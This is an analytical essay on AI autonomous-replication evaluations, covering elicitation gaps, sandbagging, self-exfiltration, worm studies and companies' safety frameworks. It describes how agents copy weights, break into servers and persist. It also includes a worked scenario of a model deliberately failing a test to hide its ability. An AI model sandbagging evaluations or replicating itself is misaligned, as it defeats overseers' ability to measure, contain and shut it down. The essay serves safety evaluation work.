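# Under-elicitation and sandbagging in AI replication tests: when a failed test can be trusted

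## What a failed replication test is taken to show

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up a working, separate copy of itself on other machines without human help. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI watch this ability closely because an operator can switch off a system that runs in one place, but stopping one that has spread requires finding every copy. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups therefore test whether AI agents can replicate or complete one part of the process. These agents are large language models connected to tools that let them run commands, use the web and respond to the results. When an agent fails, the testers tend to conclude that it can't replicate and that lighter safeguards are enough, which may well be right but isn't established by the failure alone.

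Evaluators divide the process up in slightly different ways. Most of their lists come down to these steps:

1. **Getting resources.** The copy needs a computer to run on, usually one with the specialised chips (GPUs) that large models require. The agent has to rent that machine, which takes money and often an identity check, or break into one.
2. **Obtaining the weights.** Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and whoever holds the file holds the model. Anyone can download the weights of an openly published model. A model whose developer keeps the weights private would have to copy them out of the developer's systems, which is known as self-exfiltration.
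3. **Setting up inference.** Inference is the running of a model to produce output. The agent installs the software, loads the weights and gets the model to answer requests on the new machine.
4. **Starting the copy.** A model that answers requests is not yet an agent. The original also has to move and start the program that connects the model to its tools, and give the copy something to do.
5. **Persisting.** The copy has to keep its hold on the machine through restarts, unpaid bills and attempts to remove it.

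*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) adds two conditions that seem right for the threat people have in mind. The copy must have the same functions as the original, and it must keep running if the original stops.

### The tests from 2023 to 2026

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by ARC Evals (now METR), was the first systematic attempt to test whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles they had not been prepared for. ARC Evals called these abilities autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. It built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks related to ARA, which involved work such as starting a server in Amazon's cloud and installing GPT-J, an open model, on it. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. ARC Evals wrote that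 the results could not rule out ARA in near-future agents, and that further training of the same models might produce much more competent agents.

Later work used two kinds of test. One kind, the component test, covers a single step of replication. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a benchmark of component tests called RepliBench, with tasks like passing a financial service's customer checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a subset of 11 tasks, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. The leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to get a copy onto the machine and keep access to it afterwards. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) likewise grades persistence separately from copying,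 on its own scale.

An end-to-end test requires an agent to complete the whole chain in a single run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, tested agents with one prompt and a deliberately vulnerable server. It tracked eight milestones, from finding the target to a replica that answered requests, and counted a run as a success only if the agent reached the last one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs that it did not refuse, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Because outside testers have no access to those models' weights, the agents installed the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, instead of their own. The open models in the study copied their own weights, with success rates from 0% to 33%.

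The two kinds of test can give different results for the same model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study published in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined replication across cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (weights) could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models completed a simplified version of the full chain.

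All of these tests tell the agent to replicate, so they measure ability. Whether an agent would replicate without being told to is a separate matter, which Air and colleagues call propensity. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tests propensity by giving agents ordinary operational jobs on a server cluster, such as balancing the load, and recording whether they copy themselves while doing them. An agent that makes no copies has not failed at anything, so the result is not evidence that it lacks the ability.

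### Why a success tells more than a failure

A negative result is an evaluation outcome that someone takes to show that a model lacks an ability or falls below a threshold. The evaluator has observed only that the model did not finish these tasks with the tools and number of attempts it was given. The claim that matters for safety is that the model would not finish them under any setup that a determined user, or the model itself, could plausibly create.

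One success is enough to prove that a model can replicate under the conditions of the test, provided that the scorer worked, the solution hadn't leaked and no human helped. A working replica is then very hard to explain by luck, because too many steps have to go right in order. The success may not carry over to real-world conditions, however. The targets in the Palisade study each had a single easy vulnerability and no defences, and Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such environments to "soft jelly" in remarks that appear in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Anthropic tests left out some security steps. These are fair objections to the claim that the models could replicate on the open internet, but the models still completed the test tasks.

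A failure is weaker evidence than a success because capable models also fail often. Claude Opus 4, the oldest Anthropic model in the study by Air and colleagues, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, or about 6%. At that rate, and treating runs as independent, there is about a 56% chance that ten runs would all fail. Someone who began with even odds between "this model can do it about 6% of the time" and "this model can't do it at all" would still give the first hypothesis a probability of 36% after ten failures. A single success would have ruled out the second. In an example evaluation protocol from March 2024, METR also notes large variation between repeated runs of the same agent on the same prompt, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's output.

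Running a test more times makes it easier to rule out chance as the reason a model failed. GPT-5.1 failed all 85 runs that it did not refuse, and a model with Opus 4's success rate would do that less than 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. But the number of failures reveals little about whether the set-up suited the model, since the same flaw could spoil every run. GPT-5.4, released four months after GPT-5.1, succeeded in 12 of 36 runs on the same pipeline, which is some indirect evidence that the set-up was sound. The test is therefore unlikely to have been broken, but GPT-5.1 might still have managed a replica with different tools or instructions.

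### One failed run, three causes

The scaffold (sometimes called a harness) is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of action and observation. The token budget is the amount of text the agent may read and write during a run, counted in tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word. The evaluator chooses both, and both affect the score. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools, more computation or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score the evaluator measured and the score the same model could reach with better elicitation.

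Scaffolding can make a large difference to test results. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering problems, the UK AI Security Institute compared the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agent built by outside developers. In late 2024, when the difference was largest, the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The difference has since narrowed, and the institute isn't sure why. It also acknowledges that its own results may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

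Suppose an evaluator gives an agent an empty server and tells it to get a small open model running there. The agent logs in, copies the weights across and installs the software, but the command to start the model fails. The agent tries twice more with trivial changes and gets the same error. It then writes that the server appears to be unsuitable and stops, so the run scores zero.

Perhaps the model lacks the ability. The settings it chose need more memory than the server has, and it cannot work this out from the error message. It would get stuck at the same point with any tools and any amount of time.

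The evaluator's scaffold may instead have caused the failure by cutting the line about memory when it shortened a long output to save tokens. In that case, the same model would have changed one setting and finished the task if it had seen the full message. This is under-elicitation, which occurs when a model scores below its ability because the set-up did not bring that ability out. A token budget that ran out just before the fix would have had the same effect.

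The remaining possibility is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model on an evaluation. In this version the model read the whole message and knew the remedy. It also recognised the exercise as a test of a dangerous ability, and it repeated a command that it expected to fail. (In its testing up to late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had seen models do this only on instruction.)

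The commands, the errors and the closing remark are the same in every version. An attentive reader of the log might notice the shortened output, and METR asks evaluators to have someone read every run that falls short of full marks, to check that the task, the scoring or the scaffold did not cause the failure. If the evaluator repairs the scaffold, reruns the test and sees the agent finish, then the agent had the ability and the first set-up hid it. If the agent fails again, it may lack the ability, or it may be sandbagging, since better tools help only a model that is trying. The set-up may also have another fault that nobody has found. Ordinary elicitation work can therefore reduce the doubt about under-elicitation while doing almost nothing about sandbagging, which calls for different methods.

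The causes can also combine. A model that is weak at server administration might succeed one time in five with a good scaffold and never with a poor one. Its failure with the poor scaffold would then be due partly to limited ability and partly to the test. Some of the dispute over published results also involves mixed causes. Pan and colleagues, who report that 11 of 32 systems replicated themselves in their experiments, argue that OpenAI and Google DeepMind found so little because they elicited their models inadequately, but the tasks differed as well as the scaffolds.

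METR proposes that an evaluator has not done enough elicitation if another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. In that case, a low score reflects the evaluator's effort more than the model's ability. This standard is useful because it doesn't require evaluators to prove that no better method exists, which nobody could do. However, it would miss improvements that are slow or hard to predict.

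### What depends on the result

In 2023 ARC Evals expected measurements of ARA to inform security, monitoring and alignment work. METR's protocol is more specific about the decisions: whether a developer can safely hold the model's weights, given the risk of theft; whether its staff may use the model internally; whether and how widely to deploy it; and whether to build a stronger version. A low score is a reason to go ahead in each case. If a model really cannot run itself on outside machines, a thief gains less by taking it, and the developer has less reason to watch for attempts to copy its weights. If the score is low because of under-elicitation or sandbagging, the developer relaxes those precautions around a model that needed them. In 2024 METR tentatively suggested that a model that could handle only tasks which take a skilled person less than an hour was unlikely to pose a substantial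 risk under any of these decisions. Companies have since tied release decisions less closely to replication, as Air and colleagues point out, so the importance of a negative result now varies between developers.

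## Stating the threshold and whose use of the model it covers

Before running a test, an evaluator should write down the claim that a failure would support. The claim should specify who is using the model, because "the model can't replicate" may be true of a model behind its developer's interface and false of the same model on a thief's server. It should also state a replication threshold, which is the level of replication ability at which a developer or institute calls for stronger safeguards. Without a threshold, two evaluators can read the log of the same failed run and disagree about whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

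### Which version of the model

The narrowest claim covers the model as its developer ships it, with its refusals, monitoring and standard tools. That is enough for some decisions. If a company only wants to know what customers could do with its product this month, a refusal is a real obstacle, although some customers will look for ways around it.

METR's elicitation guidelines give three reasons why evaluators should measure the ability a model would have after some enhancement. One is that other people may modify the model. The developer's own staff can do this, as can anyone who steals the weights, or anyone at all if the developer publishes them. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples, and METR expects small amounts of fine-tuning to remove most ethical refusals.

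Good security around the weights addresses much of that worry, but not METR's second reason, which is that it's hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools can get out of a model. A widely deployed model may have millions of users trying different approaches, while an evaluation team might have a few people and a few weeks.

METR's third reason is that an outside evaluator may suspect the developer of tuning the model to fail these particular tasks while leaving most of the relevant ability in place. For instance, the developer could train the model to give up whenever a task involves copying weights. This is harder to get away with if the evaluator tries to improve the model's performance instead of testing it as it arrived.

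METR wants evaluators to estimate what a model could do with a "moderate" amount of effort to enhance it. At a minimum, the evaluator fine-tunes the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, and gives it the best available scaffold. The evaluator then allows for remaining failures that look easy to fix, without having to do all the work a determined user might do. METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

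A moderate standard seems about right for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but a well-funded thief may put in more effort. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on testing for severe risks, deals with this by matching the testing effort to the access an adversary would have. Evaluators use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should also fine-tune the model.

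The main cases come out roughly like this:

| Who is using the model | What they can change | What the evaluator has to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| A customer, through a monitored interface | Prompts and outside tools | Many people looking for a way past refusals |
| An employee or thief who has the weights | Anything, including the weights | Removal of refusals, and training aimed at replication |
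| Anyone, after an open release | Anything, for as long as copies exist | All of that, plus methods that nobody has invented yet |
| The model, acting for itself | Its plan, and any tools it can find or build | Ability that it has and the evaluators failed to bring out |

### Alone or with help, and until when

Autonomous replication excludes human help, but it isn't always clear what counts as help. Most of the published tests begin with a person telling the agent to replicate, and OpenAI's definition of the ability covers models that act on instructions as well as those that act on their own initiative. An instruction therefore doesn't count as help. Renting the first server for the agent or passing an identity check on its behalf probably does.

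This matters because a thief who wanted a model to spread would have no reason not to help it. He could open the cloud account, fix an awkward driver problem and leave the agent to carry on from there. If an agent fails only at the identity check, the result is decent evidence that it can't replicate alone by renting machines, but almost no evidence about what it could do with a thief's help. The evaluator should specify what people may do before and after the run starts.

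The claim also needs an end date. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. A developer that hosts its own model can retest it as they improve. OpenAI's policy applies again when a significant change, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model or releasing its weights, means the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. But once the weights are public, the developer can't take them back if a later test goes badly, so the original claim has to cover years of other people's improvements.

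METR accounts for future improvements with a safety margin, an allowance added to the measured score for ability that better elicitation might reveal. The evaluators state that the margin is large enough to cover what more elicitation, scale or time would add. Ideally, someone later checks this claim, either by having another team try to raise the score or by comparing the projection with how agents actually perform, so that others can see if the evaluators were wrong.

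### Where replication stands in the companies' rules

It would be convenient to take the threshold from a developer's published policy, but the policies have become less specific about replication over time.

OpenAI used to treat autonomous replication as part of a category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* split that category up. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures for each covered deployment and for which it sets thresholds that trigger safeguards. "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without such thresholds. For a Tracked Category, the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it made the change because its threat models for replication, its accounts of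 how the ability would lead to harm, were not yet mature enough.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objected that defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is doomed, above all for autonomous replication. He has a point, since an immature threat model shows how little the company knows, not that the risk is small. OpenAI could reply that a threshold not tied to a specific harm would trigger safeguards more or less arbitrarily. But that is a reason to develop the threat model quickly, and the framework has no deadline for doing so.

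OpenAI's definition is also very demanding. The model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire the resources to maintain and scale its operations, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The model must do all this without using abilities that OpenAI tracks separately, such as cybersecurity. So a model that could reliably copy itself onto rented servers might still fall short, and one that spread by breaking into servers, as the agents in the Palisade study did, would arguably belong under cybersecurity. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a model lacks "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" in this sense even though the model can make working copies of itself.

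Sandbagging is another of the Research Categories. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes it as intentional underperformance, but the framework's own definition is broader and includes any significant divergence between a model's behaviour in an evaluation and under real conditions. OpenAI says it could either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or replace the model's score with a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. The second option is sensible in principle, but OpenAI doesn't explain how to calculate the bound.

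OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, none of which mentions replication by name. The closest example, in the top tier, is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". A model in the lowest tier may subtly underperform when instructed to. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, so it could presumably pass for one in the lowest tier. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

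More usefully, OpenAI writes in the same document that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under that approach, an inconclusive test leads to stronger safeguards, and a negative result has to be good enough to rule out the ability. However, OpenAI is describing past practice and does not promise to do the same every time.

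Other companies' lists differ. *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), which METR hosts on its website, defines loss of control very similarly but includes self-replication among the possible sources, alongside deception and power-seeking.

OpenAI's rules are likely to change again. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. It was responding to the July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and to early signs that its Astra model had critical cyber abilities. It doesn't appear to have published a new version since. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public, and commits the company to training frontier models without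 live internet access. If the internet restriction applies regardless of what a replication test finds, a mistaken negative result does less damage during training, but it could still mislead the company when it decides whether to deploy the model.

Google DeepMind's framework no longer has an Autonomy domain, where replication would most naturally have belonged. The first version had one, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. By version 3.0 of September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* approached loss of control through instrumental reasoning, with levels meant to identify when a model could reason well enough to undermine human control if nobody added further protections. The company described those levels as illustrative and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Google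 DeepMind (2025) also extended its protocols for models that can do AI research, reasoning that such models might act without direction and that developers would probably build them into their own work. Version 3.1, from April 2026, merges misalignment and AI research into one domain, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally had a threshold for autonomous replication. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, found that the new text only noted in parentheses that replication may warrant attention, and didn't mention self-exfiltration. The revision also replaced the older policy's goal of "containment", which was meant to cover both a model copying itself out and a thief taking the weights, with "security". Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 in February as improving the policy and making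 its decisions more transparent and accountable. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised largely around a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, with a procedure for external review. It was the fifth version to take effect in less than five months, so anyone citing the policy as a standard needs to give the version number.

### Publishing the assumptions

An evaluator who can't borrow a threshold has to write one and explain why a failed test shows that the model is below it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers should give this explanation publicly. The paper focuses on the step from failed test tasks to the conclusion that a model is safe to deploy.

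For a model that already exists, they identify three assumptions behind that step:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task itself.
- The evaluators have adequately elicited what the model can do.

The second assumption is easy to get wrong with replication. Barnett and Thiergart require that success at the test task be necessary for success at the real one. An agent's failure to pass a cloud provider's customer checks rules out replication only if the agent needs a cloud provider. It may not, since it could break into a server or use household devices, as agents have done in experiments.

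Barnett and Thiergart think all three assumptions may be defensible when the worry is misuse. Evaluators can learn what attackers know and use advantages the public lacks, such as fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training. When the worry is a model acting on its own, there is no human attacker to compare with. Evaluators would need to get close to the model's "true limit", and they could fall short because they don't know the right method or because the model is strategically underperforming. Barnett and Thiergart find it unclear how anyone could currently justify assuming full elicitation in this case.

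Replication can fall on either side of that division. Someone who steals a model and has it copy itself is misusing it, while a model that escapes from its developer is acting for itself. The same failed run could therefore be reasonable evidence that a thief couldn't get the model to copy itself, but poor evidence that the model couldn't do so in an escape.

However, the "true limit" may be stricter than necessary. A model acting alone has no engineers to fine-tune it or write it a better scaffold, at least until it can do that work itself. If the model is trying, evaluators who do that work for it may well measure more ability than it could use alone. The disagreement is then about whether evaluators can tell that a model is trying. That is not easy, but it is a narrower problem than finding the limit of everything the model could do.

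Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish a list of their assumptions, with a justification for each, for outside experts to review. Developers could withhold details that would alert attackers to new methods. If the list were missing or inadequate, development would stop, and for high-risk systems the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. Given their view of autonomy, this standard would halt any high-risk system whose safety case depended on its failing to act dangerously by itself. Many regulators would resist that, but they could require publication without adopting the probability standard. Publishing the list takes little effort, and an outsider who reads "we assumed that the agent must rent its machines" can see which assumption to challenge. The list won't help much if developers fill it with statements too general to refute.

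### A vague claim and a testable one

A developer might write that "Model X does not have autonomous replication capabilities that pose a significant risk". It's hard to think of an observation that would prove this wrong. If somebody got the model to copy itself, the developer could answer that the scaffold was unusual, that a person had helped or that the risk wasn't significant.

Here is a version that an evaluator could test, with invented numbers:

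> For six months after the test, no one who holds the weights of Model X and spends up to $100,000 on fine-tuning and scaffolding will get it to replicate itself in more than one attempt in twenty. In each attempt, the agent starts on one server with its own weights, $1,000 and an internet connection, and gets no human help after the first instruction. To succeed, it must obtain a second machine by any means and start a copy there, with the same weights and scaffold, within seven days. The copy must also keep completing ordinary tasks for 48 hours after the original stops.

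This claim covers use by a thief or an insider. Because the agent already has its weights, the claim does not cover self-exfiltration, and a developer worried about escape would need a separate one. The success rate is also open to argument. If attempts are independent and each has a one in twenty chance of success, 14 attempts give about an even chance of at least one working copy, so a developer who expects retrying to be easy should choose a much lower rate.

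The evaluator would publish the claim with its assumptions: that any simulated services in the test were no harder to use than the real ones, that the test didn't block an easier route to a machine, that the safety margin would cover six months of improvements in tools, and that the model was trying. Another team could then refute the claim by spending the $100,000 and getting the agent to succeed more than one time in twenty.

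## Choosing between single steps, simulated services and full runs

In the Model X example, the agent may get its second machine by any method. No evaluator can test every method, so a negative result always rests partly on an argument that the untested ones would also fail. The strength of that argument depends on whether the evaluator tested single steps or the whole chain, and on how closely the test matched the real task.

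Component tests are cheaper to run and short enough for an evaluator to repeat many times, and a failure points to a particular step. It is harder to tell what that failure means for replication as a whole.

### What a failed step rules out

A failed component test rules out replication only if the agent can't replicate without that step, and few steps are essential. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine, directed by an AI agent. The worm runs its language model on machines it has broken into, so it doesn't have to rent a server or prove its identity. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes two other possibilities from Zhou and Freeman's study, a model that breaches datacentres and one that scams people for computing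 credits.

Whether a step is necessary also depends on the model. Zhou and Freeman point out that a new machine can download an open model's weights from a public site, so only a model with private weights has to copy them out itself. A failure to move a large file off a guarded server is therefore good evidence that a private model can't escape, but very weak evidence that an open one can't.

Setting up inference is the hardest step to avoid because some machine has to run the copy, but not every infected machine has to. The worm installed its model only on machines with a GPU, and the weaker devices it infected sent their requests to those machines. Failing to start a model on a weaker device wouldn't have stopped the worm.

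Small models can now often manage inference too. In the Anthropic study, Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, these included small Nvidia boards, Apple computers and one of Google's AI chips. A developer will therefore find it hard to base a negative result on this step, except perhaps for models so large that they need several GPUs.

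### What only a full run tests

In a component test, the evaluator sets up everything the step depends on. The server is running, the login details are in the prompt and the right files are in the right folder. In a full run, the agent starts each step from whatever state it left things in, so it may have to deal with a half-finished installation and recall a password it saw three hours earlier.

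Guan and colleagues list several ways in which models small enough for a single GPU go wrong in this situation. The models lose track of which connection belongs to which machine. They find login details but no longer have them in working memory when they need them, or they return to an approach that has already failed. A short test with a clean start gives an agent little opportunity to make these mistakes and few surprises to deal with.

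The Anthropic study is the clearest published example of how tests of single steps and full runs can give different results. Its full run used eight machines in Google's cloud, each imitating an Android device. The agent had to spread from machine to machine, transferring files and starting a model on each. GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed the work. The smaller models could do many of the steps separately. They could also ask a larger model for help, but Tom's Hardware reports that they made no meaningful use of this option.

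Component scores alone would have led an evaluator to think these small models were closer to replicating than they were. Component scores can also underestimate an agent, because one that fails a component test might, in a full run, notice the problem and choose a different machine.

However, full runs are a poor way to find an agent's limits. If the agent gets stuck while renting a server, the run doesn't show whether it could have installed the model. Milestones, like the eight that Air and colleagues tracked, show where the agent stopped but not what it would have done next.

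One remedy is to repair the failure and let the agent continue. For example, the evaluator rents the server, hands over the login details and records the intervention. An agent that finishes after one repair is probably much nearer to the threshold than one that needs nine. The assisted run is also evidence of what the agent could do with help from someone who stole it, since the thief could make the same repair. If the agent can't finish even with generous help, the negative result is considerably stronger than an unassisted failure.

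### When the test is harder or easier than the real task

Researchers can't let an agent open accounts at a real bank with false documents or break into strangers' servers, so they build substitutes, such as a mock bank, an imitation cloud provider or a closed network. Guan and colleagues ran all their experiments in an isolated virtual network.

A substitute never matches the real service exactly, and whether it is harder or easier affects which results the evaluator can trust. If it is harder, an agent that fails the test may still succeed against the real service, so the evaluator can't trust a failure. If it is easier, a success may not carry over to the real service, but a failure is more convincing because an agent that fails the easier version should also fail the real one.

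Mock services are often harder than they look, because they offer only what their builder thought of. A real cloud provider has help pages, support staff, free trials and resellers. Its documentation was probably in the model's training data, while a newly invented provider's was not. A mock service may also reject an unusual request that the real one would have accepted.

A bigger problem is that the test usually includes only one provider, while an agent in the real world could try many. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of getting past any given provider's checks. An evaluator who runs it five times against one mock provider has a 77% chance of seeing only failures. If the same agent could try fifty real providers, and each decided independently, it would have about a 92% chance of getting past at least one. Providers look for many of the same warning signs, so their decisions wouldn't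 be fully independent and the real figure would be lower, though still far above 5%.

Blocking internet access can hide an ability completely. The worm in the study by Guan and colleagues exploited three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after its language model's training data ended. It did this by reading public advisories about them while it was running. Without them, the worm might well have failed on those machines, and the evaluator would have recorded a failure caused by a lack of publicly available information.

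Missing tools cause the same kind of error. An agent that can't receive text messages will fail an identity check that texts it a code, however capable the model is. A real user would buy a phone number, and an agent with money and internet access might do the same.

Planted weaknesses can instead make a test overstate how far a worm would spread. Guan and colleagues put common real-world vulnerabilities on every machine in their network. Their results show how well the worm finds and uses existing weaknesses, but not how far it would get in an ordinary office network, where many machines may have no weakness it could find.

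Naming the target in the prompt generally makes a test easier, because the agent doesn't have to find a suitable machine or decide which one is worth the effort. But it can also make the test harder by keeping the agent on a machine it would otherwise have abandoned. An agent that can choose its targets on a network of a hundred machines can ignore ninety that it can't break into.

An evaluator who hopes to report a negative result should therefore make the test easier than reality wherever an exact match is impossible, so that a failure is meaningful evidence that the model can't do the real task. This is uncomfortable for a developer, because more models will pass and someone will have to explain why a pass on an easy test isn't an emergency.

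### Objections to the Anthropic study

Most criticism of Zhou and Freeman's work concerns how easy they made the full run. Each imitation device accepted commands over the network without a password, so the agent didn't need to break in. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile account of the study, quotes Anthropic calling this an "upper bound on real-world success". Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech similarly objected that the network was an emulation and the exploit was trivial, as Bonifacic reports in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (2026).

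Some cheap Android TV boxes leave the factory with the same debugging port open and hardly any check on who connects, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, had already exploited such boxes and had infected more than two million devices at its peak. Ordinary Android devices have several layers of protection on that port, so the test was roughly realistic for the least secure devices on the market and much too easy for the rest.

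Bailey also considers "self-replicating" a misnomer, and the critics have the stronger argument here. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte and could not have fitted on the machines it was spreading to. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on each machine. Because Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than GLM-5.2, the result doesn't meet Pan and colleagues' condition that a copy have the same functions as the original. The result does show that GLM-5.2 can direct the steps of replication, which is worrying but is a different ability from copying itself.

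Tom's Hardware points out that the models that can complete the sequence are still too big to fit on the devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. That forecast relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general index of AI ability, and on GLM-5.2's position on it. A small model could match GLM-5.2's overall score and still be worse at long chains of server work, so the date is best treated as a rough guess.

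Other objections are about how much harm such a replicator could do. Tom's Hardware points out that the small models would take days to set up inference on a TV box, while conventional malware needs seconds, and that moving files of several gigabytes would create easily detected traffic. Anthropic estimates that a fleet as large as Kimwolf would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. These are good reasons not to panic about TV boxes, but they have little bearing on whether a model can replicate, unless the threshold includes a minimum speed or scale.

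Freedom Bunker suggests that Anthropic, which sells closed models, is building a case for restricting open ones. It's fair to consider that interest when reading the company's forecasts, but it doesn't change how many machines GLM-5.2 reached.

The simplifications make the small models' failure on the full run stronger evidence of inability than the same failure in a realistic network, because Zhou and Freeman had removed what would often be the hardest step. The remaining doubt is mostly about the set-up. Tom's Hardware mentions a hybrid design in which ordinary code does the routine work and the model handles anything unexpected. With that design, a small model would avoid much of the long sequence it struggles with.

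Guan and colleagues provide some evidence that such help can make a large difference. They argue that earlier evaluators dismissed single-GPU models mainly because those models know less, and that a good scaffold can supply the missing information. Their worm spread using a single-GPU model. But a machine with a proper GPU has much more capacity than a TV box, so their success doesn't contradict the failures Zhou and Freeman saw.

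### Multiplying the steps

Component tests produce a success rate for each step, and it's tempting to multiply the rates to estimate the chance of completing the chain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, does this in his newsletter for the worm by Guan and colleagues. He gives success rates of about 80% for detecting vulnerabilities, about 53% for exploiting them and 88% for copying itself across afterwards, the last with the help of ready-made tools. The product is

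0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37% for a full attack. Clark considers this high enough to be concerning and low enough for the set-up to make a useful test of future open models.

The calculation is right for an agent that gets one try at each step and stops at the first failure, but real agents try again. The table below uses the same three rates and assumes that tries are independent. In one column the agent repeats only the failed step, and in the other it has to start over from the first step.

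| Tries allowed | Repeating only the failed step | Starting the chain again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 74% | 61% |
| 3 | 89% | 75% |
| 5 | 98% | 90% |

An evaluator who multiplied the steps' single-try success rates could report that an agent will probably fail, even though it would succeed almost nine times in ten if allowed three tries per step.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. A success rate of 53% could mean that the worm has about an even chance against any machine each time it tries, so enough retries will get it into nearly every machine. It could also mean that the worm always gets into 53% of machines and never into the others, in which case retries can't raise the rate for the whole chain above 53%.

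The worm's actual results suggest something in between. Guan and colleagues ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on a network of 33 machines. On average it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The step from control to copying works out at 88%, which matches Clark's figure. From identified vulnerabilities to controlled machines it is 74%, well above his 53%, so he may be counting individual attempts where these averages count results after a week. (The paper gives 73.8% as the share of the network that the worm exploited, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%.)

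Overall, the worm copied itself to 62% of the machines. If 37% is the success rate for a single attempt, two independent attempts per machine would give about 60%. The worm had a week, presumably enough time for more than two attempts, so some machines probably could not be infected however often it tried. This inference is rough because the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing.

A success rate per machine can also understate an agent's chance of replicating, because the agent needs only one working copy. If it has a 37% chance of success on each of ten machines and makes one independent attempt at each, it has about a 99% chance of making at least one copy. The same agent can therefore have very different success rates against a single named server and against a whole network.

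Multiplying component success rates can also overestimate an agent's chance of completing a full run. The agent can't recover from some failures, as when a provider closes its account or it locks itself out of its only server. Component rates also leave out mistakes that appear only when an agent combines the steps, which is why the small models in the Anthropic study failed. The product of component rates is therefore useful for planning a test but shouldn't be the basis of a verdict. Even a few full runs will show whether the estimate is badly wrong.

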